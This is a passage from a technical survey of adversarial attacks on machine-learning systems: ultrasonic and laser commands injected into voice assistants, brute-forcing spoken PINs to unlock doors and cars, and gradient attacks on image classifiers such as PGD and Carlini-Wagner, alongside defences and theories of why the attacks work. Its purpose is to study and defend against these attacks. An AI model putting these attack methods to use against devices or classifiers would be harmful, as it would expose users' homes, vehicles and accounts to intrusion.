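In a more realistic test, the researchers aimed a laser from a bell tower at a Google Home on an office windowsill 75 metres away. The command worked through a closed double-glazed window, which would have blocked the ultrasound in the tests by Roy and colleagues. But the attacker needs a clear view of the microphone and has to aim precisely, which is much easier with a speaker on a windowsill than with a phone in someone's hand. A wide beam that lit the whole device made aiming easier but reached only about 10 metres. The owner might also notice the spot of light. An invisible infrared laser avoided this, but for safety the researchers tried it only at 30 centimetres.

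### Why a better recogniser would not help

Attacks that use ultrasound or a laser do not rely on adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the recogniser transcribes the command correctly. The signal that leaves the microphone contains the command, and anyone who played it back would hear it. In the attacks on DeepSpeech, by contrast, the recogniser transcribed different words from those a person heard in the same recording.

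Training the recogniser to resist small perturbations would therefore not stop these attacks. A recogniser that handles noise and distortion better might recognise more of the attack commands, because the squared term distorts them. Roy and colleagues found that an open-source recogniser recognised words sent by ultrasound about as accurately as words spoken by people.

One fault lies in the sensor. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, group these attacks with similar ones on cameras, motion sensors and medical devices. They point out that a system cannot authenticate the step in which a sensor turns a physical quantity into an electrical one. Even if cryptography shows that a digital recording came from a particular microphone and that nobody changed it afterwards, it cannot show that a voice caused the voltage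 inside the microphone.

The other fault is that many assistants accept commands from anyone. Liu, Kapadia and Williamson (2023), in *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio*, describe a 2017 Burger King advertisement that said "OK, Google" and made smart speakers in people's homes read out a description of a hamburger. A television presenter's joke made Amazon Echo devices try to order a $160 dollhouse. Both commands were ordinary audible speech, so even a perfect microphone would have passed them on.

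Sensor attacks and model attacks can overlap. *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation* describes VRIFLE, which uses ultrasound to add a computed perturbation to someone's speech while they are talking, so that the recogniser outputs different words from the ones they said. The microphone picks up a sound that people can't hear, and the model misinterprets the combined audio. A more robust recogniser could help against VRIFLE, but not against a plain command sent by ultrasound.

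### Defences at the microphone

The most direct remedy is to stop ultrasound before it reaches the parts that square it. Zhang and colleagues recommend microphones that suppress ultrasound and cite the iPhone 6 Plus, which rejected their commands and responded to the wake phrase only from 2 centimetres away. They do not explain why it was resistant, and the later iPhone 7 Plus accepted commands from 18 centimetres away.

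A new microphone design does not protect devices that people already own. *MetaGuardian* (2025) notes that modifying commercial microphones and adding external filters are both difficult in practice, and proposes a protective layer of acoustic metamaterial instead. For attacks through a table, a tablecloth is a cheaper measure. According to SciTechDaily, the team behind *SurfingAttack* suggested putting the phone on one because soft woven fabric transmits the vibrations poorly.

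Sugawara and colleagues suggest blocking lasers with an opaque barrier that sound can travel around but light cannot. They found microphone designs with such barriers, mostly intended to protect the membrane from sudden changes in pressure, but did not test any. Some manufacturers already cover the chip with opaque resin. The experiment on the opened microphone suggests that the resin would weaken a laser attack but not prevent it, because the membrane also responds to light.

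Liu, Zhu and colleagues propose a more active defence, in which a device emits its own ultrasound to disrupt any ultrasonic command while leaving normal speech intact. The defender does not know the timing or frequency of an attack in advance, so the researchers vary both at random when they compute the disrupting signal.

#### Looking for the squared term

Software can look for the distortion m², which an ultrasonic command leaves behind and a human voice does not. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on ten of their 24 recordings of "Hey Siri", with half of the ten sent by ultrasound. It classified the other 14 correctly. All the recordings used synthetic voices and the same two words, so the test shows only that detection is possible.

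Roy and colleagues tested the idea much more thoroughly. Voices contain almost no energy below 50 Hz, but squaring a speech signal m produces some there. Fans and wind also make sounds that low, so energy alone is poor evidence of an attack. The detector therefore checks whether the low-frequency energy rises and falls with the speech, as m² should. Because m² is never negative, it also pushes the peaks of the sound wave further in one direction than the other, and the detector measures this imbalance too.

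The researchers tested the detector on seven hours of ultrasonic commands and five hours of human speech. When the attacker did not try to hide the traces, 98 per cent of the detector's alarms were correct and it caught 99 per cent of attacks. Across all attacks, the figures were 97 and 98 per cent. The attacker can add low-frequency noise to break the link between the traces and the speech, but this raises the energy below 50 Hz, which the detector also measures. In early tests, some of 4,000 attempts to disguise an attack came close to passing as normal speech, so the researchers added the check for imbalance. With this check, the detector's accuracy remained above 99 per cent against several kinds of added noise.

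This is the best-supported defence against ultrasound, but its false alarms matter more than they appear to from these figures. More than half of the test recordings were attacks. If the tests kept that proportion, the detector would reject nearly 3 per cent of genuine commands, or almost one a day in a home that gives 30. Most homes will never be attacked, so nearly all alarms would be false. Roy and colleagues have no proof that an attacker cannot evade the detector, and it works only for speech. It would probably miss a laser attack, because the microphone's response to light was close to linear and should leave little trace of a squared term.

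#### Comparing several microphones

Air absorbs ultrasound faster than audible sound, so an ultrasonic command weakens noticeably between two microphones on the same device. Roy and colleagues found that this difference in strength distinguished attacks from speech well, until they evened it out by sending two ultrasonic beams from opposite sides. They dropped the method, partly because many phones and watches have too few microphones for it.

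A narrow laser beam should be easier to detect in this way because it reaches only one microphone. Every device that Sugawara and colleagues tested had several microphones but obeyed a command that reached only one, so comparing the microphones' signals would have been a new safeguard. An attacker might defeat it with several lasers or a beam wide enough to cover the whole device. Sugawara and colleagues did not build the defence, so their work does not establish how effective it would be.

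### Checking who gave the command

Voice matching, a possible remedy for the other fault, did badly in tests. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and then played "Hey Siri" in 89 others, and 35 of them woke the phone. They could also build the phrase from fragments of other words, such as "he", "cake", "city" and "carry". Sugawara and colleagues trained three phones and a tablet on a real woman's voice. Each device then accepted at least one of the 18 English voices of an online text-to-speech service.

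The phones and the tablet also checked only the wake phrase. After a matching "Hey Siri" or "OK Google", they carried out a command in a man's voice, so an attacker with one recording of the owner saying the wake phrase could add any command to it. Smart speakers were more permissive, using voice recognition mainly to personalise their answers. They refused purchases requested in an unfamiliar voice but would unlock a door. Stricter matching would now have to detect better imitations, as Liu, Kapadia and Williamson describe a system that can copy a voice from five seconds of speech.

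Requiring a spoken PIN for risky commands protects better if the number of attempts is limited. Alexa allowed three wrong attempts before it required the phone app. Google Assistant left the check to the maker of each connected product, and one popular smart lock allowed unlimited guesses. A program speaking four-digit codes in a synthetic voice needed up to 36 hours to find the right one and open the door. Other products required no PIN. A garage door opener obeyed immediately, and a third-party service let the researchers unlock a Tesla by voice, though not start it. They could unlock a Ford and start its engine by guessing the PIN, but the engine stopped when someone tried to drive away.

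These tests are from 2020 or earlier, and the companies may have changed their products since. Sugawara and colleagues reported the problems to the manufacturers before publishing.

A PIN also no longer protects the owner once an attacker has overheard it. Sugawara and colleagues suggest that the assistant ask a simple question, different each time, before it carries out a sensitive command. Someone aiming a laser through a closed window may not hear the question, but the hidden microphone in *SurfingAttack* would pick it up, and the attacker could send the answer through the table. For some commands, Siri and the Alexa app required the owner to unlock the phone's screen, which an attacker could not do with another voice command. Each extra step makes voice control less convenient, which is a reason to reserve such checks for commands that open doors, spend money or reveal private messages.

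## Why small changes mislead the models

Ultrasonic commands work because of how microphones respond, but the panda, turtle and stop-sign attacks exploit properties of the models or their training data. The linear explanation accounts for the size of the effect, since many tiny changes add up, but it does not explain why a network trained on photographs of animals should depend on such faint patterns.

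### Faint patterns that predict the label

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that the faint patterns in an image are real evidence of what it shows. Ordinary training adjusts a classifier only to predict labels well, so it will use any pattern that helps, whether or not people can see it. If a barely visible texture is common in photographs of cats and rare in photographs of dogs, it is as good a clue as the ears. But a small perturbation can reverse the texture without changing the ears.

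They call any function f that turns an image into a number a feature. It might measure how furry the picture looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and f scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if

E[ y·f(x) ] > 0,

where E is the average over the data. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every image:

E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0.

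A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered images but not after an attacker alters them. If y·f(x) averages 0.3 and the attacker can lower it by 0.5 on every image, the average becomes −0.2, and the feature points to the wrong class.

To test whether networks really learn from such features, the researchers built a training set in which almost nothing else could help:

1. They trained a common type of network, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs in ten classes.
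2. They chose a target class for each training image. In one version the choice was random. In the other, every image got the next class on the list, so dogs became frogs and frogs became horses.
3. They perturbed each image until the network assigned it to the target class, keeping the L2 norm of the change within 0.5. Spread evenly, that is about 2.3 grey levels per value.
4. They replaced the correct label with the target class. To a person, the result looks like a collection of mislabelled photographs.
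5. They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

They repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs and birds.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on the ImageNet version |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

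Random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence, although its figures are the lowest. Every visible feature in that training set matches the wrong label, so a network that relied on those features would call dogs frogs and get almost every ordinary photograph wrong. To reach 43.7 per cent, the network must have learned the faint patterns in the perturbations, and ordinary photographs of frogs must contain them too.

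A second experiment removed the non-robust features instead. The researchers took a network that had undergone adversarial training, meaning it had learned from adversarial examples made against it. For each training image, they changed an unrelated picture until it produced nearly the same internal values in this network as the training image did. The new pictures contained mainly the patterns that the robust network used. A fresh network, trained on them in the ordinary way, correctly classified 85.4 per cent of unaltered test images and 48.2 per cent under an attack limited to an L2 norm of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original photographs gave 95.3 and 4.5 per cent. So ordinary training can produce a fairly robust network if non-robust features are largely removed from the data.

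The idea also explains transfer. Two networks trained on separate photographs of the same things will find many of the same faint patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the relabelled images. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the types that had learned most from those images.

### Objections to the relabelling experiment

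The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations also carried faint traces of robust features. With random targets, a picture's visible content is unrelated to its new label, so even a trace could help a network learn. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten features he could prove were robust. It reached 23.5 per cent on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs after training on the random version, but only 6.8 per cent after training on the fixed one, which is worse than guessing. The result for random targets therefore overstates what non-robust features can do, perhaps by more than this simple classifier could detect, but the objection does not undermine the result for the fixed version.

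Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without perturbations. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1 per cent accuracy, used it to label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these errors reached 49.7 per cent accuracy on ordinary photographs. Wallace concludes that the wrong labels pass on information about the first network, and that the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of this. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, reply that the information passed on consists of useful features. If the first network labels a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green with frogs, the second network can learn that association, which often gives the right answer. If the first network had relied on patterns that did not hold for new photographs, the second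 would have failed on them too. Wallace's experiment shows that learning from wrong labels is less strange than it sounds, but gives no reason to doubt that the perturbations contain useful patterns.

The most damaging reply to the paper's title came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He built adversarial examples that exploit the quirks of a single network. An ordinary attack lowers the loss for the target class on the attacked network f. His attack also keeps ten other networks, f₁ to f₁₀, on the correct class y, by minimising

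loss(f, x′, target) + average over i of loss(fᵢ, x′, y).

A pattern that really is typical of the target class would push the other networks towards that class, so the second term removes it. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the next class on the list as the target. The table gives his results for changes of up to 8 grey levels.

| Measure | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
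|---|---|---|
| Success against the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Transfer to a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the relabelled images: accuracy with correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the relabelled images: accuracy with shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's attack fooled the original network nearly every time, but a new network trained on the altered images learned nothing useful from the alterations. It learned from what the pictures visibly showed and, because the labels had been shifted, classified dogs as frogs. Even when the images came from the ordinary attack, a new network learned the shifted labels better than the correct ones, so how much a network relies on faint patterns in this experiment depends on the set-up.

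Engstrom and colleagues accept that such examples exist and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They point out that the examples without useful features also failed to transfer, as their account of transfer predicts. An attacker who targets a commercial model through a public surrogate needs patterns that both models use, but one who has the model's parameters can also exploit flaws specific to it. Removing non-robust features would therefore not stop every white-box attack.

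### Distance to the nearest error

One geometric explanation starts from the mistakes a classifier makes on images with random noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) asked how close the nearest misclassified image should be, given how often the classifier makes those mistakes.

Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, as it is for a linear classifier, and that the noise changes each value by a random amount with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. However many pixels there are, that part also has standard deviation σ. If a share μ of the noisy images end up on the wrong side, the distance from the clean image to the boundary is

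d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the curve below it. For μ = 1 per cent, this point is −2.33. With σ = 0.1, the boundary is 0.23 away. The noise itself is much longer, because it spreads over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and its typical L2 norm is 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. A classifier that withstands 99 per cent of random changes of that size can therefore still fail after a change less than a twentieth as large, if the change points in the right direction.

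Ford and colleagues measured both quantities for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and most test images fell close to the line that the formula predicts. On this evidence, adversarial examples are about as close to the test images as one should expect from a classifier that makes some errors in noise, and strangely shaped decision boundaries aren't needed to explain them.

Assuming a flat boundary between labels gives only approximate predictions. For one photograph of a panda, 0.1 per cent of the noisy versions were classified as "miniature poodle", which predicts an error at a distance of 0.246, but the researchers found one at 0.189. When they accepted any wrong label, they found the panda classified as an indri, a kind of lemur, at 0.024. Adversarial training made one digit classifier more robust to small perturbations but no more accurate in noise, which is inconsistent with a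 flat boundary.

A theorem about bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise holds whatever the shape of the classifier's decision boundary. If a classifier misclassifies a share μ of the noisy versions of an image, and μ is below one half, then at least half of those versions lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This proves that adversarial examples exist near noisy images, but not that they exist near the clean original. The geometric account also doesn't explain why networks make mistakes in noise, as Ilyas and colleagues point out. Non-robust features could be the reason, since noise should damage faint patterns more than obvious ones. The two accounts would then describe the same weakness in different ways.

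Both accounts use part of the linear explanation. Ford's formula assumes a flat boundary, and faint features are both useful and easy to reverse because many weak signals add up. But the linear explanation is incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues point to adversarial examples in regions where a network is far from linear, and to less linear classifiers that are no more robust. Their second experiment is further evidence, because the same type of network became much more robust when only its training images changed.

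### Features that overlap inside the network

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have looked for an explanation in how networks store features. In what they call superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. Suppose one feature overlaps with 100 others, and each of those adds 5 per cent of its own strength to the first. An attacker who activates all 100 at a strength of 0.1 raises the first feature by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, even though nothing in the picture resembles that feature.

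*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. It would explain why perturbations look like noise, since they combine many unrelated features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes the more modest claim that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable for other reasons. In this account, correlations in the data determine which features overlap. Networks trained on similar data should then have similar overlaps, which would explain why attacks transfer between them.

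*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects interference between unrelated features with the useful evidence that Ilyas and colleagues describe, although the two seem different. It proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so the remaining features overlap less. The researchers tested this on artificial data in which they had chosen which features were robust, and the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. Nobody has a list of the robust features in real photographs, so the test shows that the mechanism can work but not how much of the panda's misclassification it explains.

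### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

If non-robust features help a classifier, giving them up should make it less accurate. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that this loss is unavoidable for some data.

In one example, the label y is +1 or −1, and one feature equals the label 95 per cent of the time. Suppose there are also 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature gives the right answer about 51 per cent of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.01, so the average is centred three standard deviations on the correct side of zero and gives the right answer 99.9 per cent of the time.

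An attacker who can shift every value by 0.06 moves the average of the weak features from 0.03y to −0.03y, and a classifier that relies on that average is then wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. The same shift hardly affects the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1. A classifier that uses the strong feature is right 95 per cent of the time with or without an attack, while one that uses the weak features does better until someone attacks it. The theorem shows that if a classifier's ordinary error rate on these data is e, its robust accuracy is at most 19e. At 99 per cent ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy cannot exceed 19 per cent, and at 96 per cent it cannot exceed 76 per cent. This limit applies to every possible classifier, so more training data would not help.

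Real networks show the same pattern. In the tests by Ilyas and colleagues on CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy from 95.3 to 90.8 per cent while it raised robust accuracy at an L2 norm of 0.25 from 4.5 to 82.5 per cent. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that smaller perturbations were enough to fool the more accurate ones. This correlation among existing designs does not show that a designer has to choose between accuracy and robustness. However, Tsipras and colleagues found that with few training images, adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits.

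The theorem holds because no classifier can be both very accurate and robust on its data. Ilyas and colleagues describe similar data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Ordinary training still finds an accurate but fragile one, while adversarial training finds the robust one. Nakkiran gives a simpler case, in which each image is all black or all white apart from slight pixel noise. A linear classifier can separate them even if an attacker changes every pixel value by 0.9. He gave 10 per cent of the training images the wrong label and trained a network until it fitted nearly all of them, including the mislabelled ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The fragility came from memorising wrong labels, which did not improve the network's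 real accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues note that people, who seem to combine accuracy with robustness, score lower than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because they do not use the fragile clues. Researchers do not yet know whether photographs in general resemble the example in the theorem. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes the trade-off to shortcuts that hold only in the conditions where the data was collected. A model that relied on the causes of a label would lose some accuracy in those conditions but keep working in others. That argument concerns changed conditions, not attackers, though a perturbation that reverses a shortcut exploits the same dependence on shortcuts.

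### Whether people are sensitive to the same changes

The definition of an adversarial example used so far rules out examples that fool people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) therefore counts an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label people gave the unaltered picture.

The researchers computed perturbations against ten ImageNet networks at once, after adding a layer that blurs the outer parts of a picture as the eye does. Each perturbation pushed a picture towards the other member of a pair: cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. The 38 participants saw a picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that cut processing short, and pressed one of two buttons. The changes, of up to 32 grey levels, were visible. Because any visible noise might cause mistakes, some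 pictures carried the same perturbation upside down, which kept its strength but destroyed its match with the picture.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports results for the same number of people, pairs of classes and perturbation size, and probably the same data. Participants' error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval) when the perturbation was the right way up. The perturbation may have covered the parts of the picture that identify a dog, so this does not prove that people saw a hint of a cat in the dog. In a version without a time limit, people made mistakes on 13.5 per cent of the cat and dog pictures, compared with 8.9 per cent of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that covered detail could explain part of the effect.

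Their later experiments avoid this problem. Nearly 1,200 people looked at two versions of a photograph for as long as they liked and chose which one looked more like a cat, for example. The changes ranged from 2 to 16 grey levels.

| Pair of pictures | Participants | Choices in the predicted direction, above the 50% expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less so | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
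| Another object made more cat-like, and the same object with that perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| An object pushed towards one wrong class, and the same object pushed towards another | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

Cats represent all the classes tested here, and the ranges are again 95 per cent confidence intervals. The third design is the most convincing because both pictures have a computed perturbation and only the target differs. The bias grew with the size of the change.

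People are somewhat sensitive to the patterns that mislead networks, so Ilyas and colleagues go a little too far in describing them as "incomprehensible to humans". But the effect on people is far smaller. A network changes its label, often with high confidence, while people forced to choose which of two pictures of the same vase looks more cat-like pick the predicted one about 56% of the time, and would still call both a vase. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the shared sensitivity to statistical regularities in natural images, and found that networks that rely more on shape produce perturbations closer to what people perceive.

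Studies with more conspicuous images disagree about how well people's choices match a machine's. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, people tried to guess which label a machine had given. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), their guesses were right well above chance for most of the images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found the agreement weak and attributed it to educated guesses from cues such as colour. When the images and answer choices were more tightly controlled, agreement fell to near chance. Such guesswork is less likely to explain the choices between two nearly identical photographs.

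### What test accuracy and small perturbations measure

Researchers usually test a classifier on photographs from the same source as its training images. Any faint pattern that predicts the label in one set also predicts it in the other, so the test cannot distinguish a network that recognises frogs by their shape from one that recognises them by a texture people cannot see. In the relabelling experiment, a network that had never seen a correctly labelled frog still recognised many frogs. High test accuracy therefore suggests that a model will do well on similar photographs, but it is weak evidence that the model recognises objects in anything like the way people do.

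*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* adds that people may be partly at fault, because they may be unable to see or understand patterns spread across a whole image. If these patterns are real regularities, a model that uses them is not simply mistaken about the world, but it is still unreliable for anyone who expects it to recognize a stop sign by its shape and lettering.

Models can also fail without an attacker. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on noisy pictures and tested it on photographs with heavy random noise. It labelled 57 per cent of them correctly, but only 10 per cent of JPEG copies that look almost the same to a person. It recognised a space shuttle in one noisy photograph with 99 per cent confidence, but labelled the JPEG copy a submarine.

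Results like this support critics who think the field pays too much attention to perturbations with a small norm. Justin Gilmer, who led the study of noise with Nicolas Ford, has argued since 2018 that such attacks are an artificial test with little bearing on security. A real attacker seldom has to keep every pixel within 8 grey levels of an original. The strip of black tape on the 35 mph sign and the "$$$" written over a dog are large changes in a small area, and the people who got past the phishing detector cropped and blurred their images. Improving a model's performance on the artificial test can also reduce its accuracy in ordinary conditions. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on pictures with severely altered contrast from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent, and also lowered its accuracy in simulated fog.

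Engstrom and colleagues agree that small-norm changes are only a tiny part of what a model should withstand, but they defend these changes as a way to test whether a model relies on the same features as people. The artificial limit helps with this because a change of two grey levels clearly does not turn a dog into a frog. A low score shows that the model depends on something people hardly use, but a model with a high score may still fail under other kinds of change, such as poor light or a sticker on the sign.

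## Training on attacks, and how defences have been tested

The most direct defence is to train a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Szegedy and colleagues tried this in 2013, but their search for each example was too slow to repeat throughout training, whereas the fast gradient sign method was quick enough.

### Training against a one-step attack

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to minimise

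½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y).

This is the average of the loss on an image x and the loss on an altered copy, both with the correct label y. The program recomputes the alteration as the network's parameters θ change, so the network trains on examples that exploit its current weaknesses.

On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, adversarial training cut the error rate under the fast gradient sign attack from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, since random changes mostly cancel out. Two networks trained that way still misclassified 86.2 and 90.4 per cent of the adversarial digits. In a network enlarged to 1,600 units per layer, adversarial training also cut the error rate on unaltered digits from 1.14 per cent to an average of 0.78 per cent.

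Two other results were less encouraging. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an adversarial digit, its average confidence was still 81.4 per cent. Adversarial digits made on the original network also fooled the trained one 19.6 per cent of the time, slightly more often than digits made on the trained network itself. An attacker who knows a network's parameters should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the difference, though small, suggests that a single step along the trained network's own gradient did not find the worst perturbation.

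A one-step attack tries only one point within the allowed range. A network can lower its loss at that point without lowering it elsewhere, and an attack that takes several smaller steps may then find points where the loss is still high. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observed this when they trained networks on one-step examples with a large allowed range (ε). The networks learned to handle that narrow set of perturbations, but they did poorly on unaltered images and had no resistance to a multi-step attack. With a small ε, the loss was often close enough to linear for training on one-step examples to work reasonably well.

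Testing with a one-step attack is just as unreliable. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70 per cent accuracy with ε = 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who may change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could really be that accurate. The attack used in that paper had failed to find perturbations that would have fooled the classifier.

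### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues started from a definition of what a robust classifier should achieve. They looked for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E over (x, y) of [ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ], with no value in δ larger than ε.

In the inner part, the maximum, the attacker looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the defender chooses parameters that keep this worst loss low on average. If the worst loss is low enough for an image, no perturbation within the limit can change the label the model gives it.

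Finding the exact maximum for a deep network is usually infeasible, so the researchers approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient and move every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

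In symbols, each repetition is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)) ),

where Π stands for the pulling back, or projection. Apart from the random start, this is the basic iterative method that Kurakin and colleagues used on their printed photographs. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2 grey levels within a limit of 8, which leaves room to reach the edge of the allowed range and then change direction. The training program runs PGD on each image and adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on the result.

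The method depends on PGD coming close to the true maximum loss. To check this, the researchers ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would do much better. This is good evidence about gradient attacks, but it doesn't rule out a rare, much worse perturbation that none of the runs came near.

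The table gives the accuracy of their trained networks. In the last row, the attacker computed the examples on a separately trained copy of the network.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, strongest version tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD, transferred from a copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The MNIST figure depends on the strength of the attack. Accuracy was 93.2 per cent under a single run of 40 steps and 89.3 per cent under 20 runs of 100 steps. On CIFAR-10, the network still failed on more than half of the attacked images, and its accuracy on unaltered images was about 8 points lower than the 95.2 per cent the same design reached with ordinary training.

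Larger networks did better. A robust classifier has to give the same answer throughout a small region around each image, which takes a more complicated decision boundary than separating the images themselves. The smallest networks could not learn such a boundary and gave every image the same label.

#### What the extra steps cost

Training with seven PGD steps requires seven gradient calculations before each usual update, so each round takes several times as long. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that the ten-step version now in common use requires about nine times as much computation per round as ordinary training.

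Researchers have stayed interested in one-step methods because they need less computation, and adding noise to the image before the step makes them work better. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares one such method, N-FGSM, with ten-step training on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. With changes of up to 8 grey levels, the one-step method came close to ten-step training, with robust accuracy of 22.7 per cent against 23.8 per cent. At 32 grey levels, it failed completely, with robust accuracy of zero against 4.1 per cent for ten-step training.

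### Defensive distillation

Researchers also proposed defences meant to make networks robust without the extra computation that training on attacks requires. The best known, defensive distillation, reportedly reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95 to 0.5 per cent. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that it had mainly stopped those attacks from working, without making the networks much more robust.

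Defensive distillation changes the last step of the classifier, which turns scores into confidences. If Zᵢ is the score for class i, the confidence becomes

e^(Zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ e^(Zⱼ/T),

where T is called the temperature. A high temperature brings the confidences closer together. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records its confidences for every training image. A second network of the same size then learns to reproduce these confidences, also at temperature 100. In use, this second network runs at temperature 1. Its designers hoped that learning from graded confidences, and not from a single correct label, would stop the network from fitting the training images too closely.

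Because training divides the scores by 100, the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. In Carlini and Wagner's experiment, the absolute values of an image's scores added up to an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the network runs at temperature 1, it no longer divides the scores. Scores of 4 for "panda" and 2 for "gibbon" would become 400 and 200, and the confidence in "gibbon" would be about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The usual 32-bit number format cannot represent such a small value, so the computer rounds both it and the gradient to zero.

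An attack that follows this gradient has no direction to move in. It stops at the original image, and the tester records a success for the defence. Adversarial examples are still close by. Carlini and Wagner point out that dividing the scores by T again before computing the loss is enough to make the 2013 search work. (The same correction did not rescue the fast gradient sign method, and they could not explain why.)

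#### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Their own attack works with the scores directly. For a target class t, it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

f(x′) = max( largest Zᵢ(x′) among the other classes − Zₜ(x′), −κ ).

With κ = 0, f is positive as long as some other class has a higher score than the target, and reaches zero when the target catches up. The program can then work only on making the change smaller. With a higher κ, it keeps raising the target's score relative to the others until the target leads by κ, which gives a more confident mistake. The program searches for the smallest c that still produces the target label. To keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, it writes the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and adjusts w, which can take any value.

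The researchers chose this f after comparing seven candidates. The loss used in earlier attacks did worst because its gradient is tiny near the original image and grows steeply further away, so no single value of c works in both places.

Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image they tried, with or without distillation. On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the average L2 norm of the change needed to reach a random target from 0.33 to 0.60. They also broke the defence without using its gradient, by making high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary network and transferring them to the distilled one. They recommend testing any new defence this way, since a robust model should resist such examples too.

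### Obfuscated gradients and adaptive attacks

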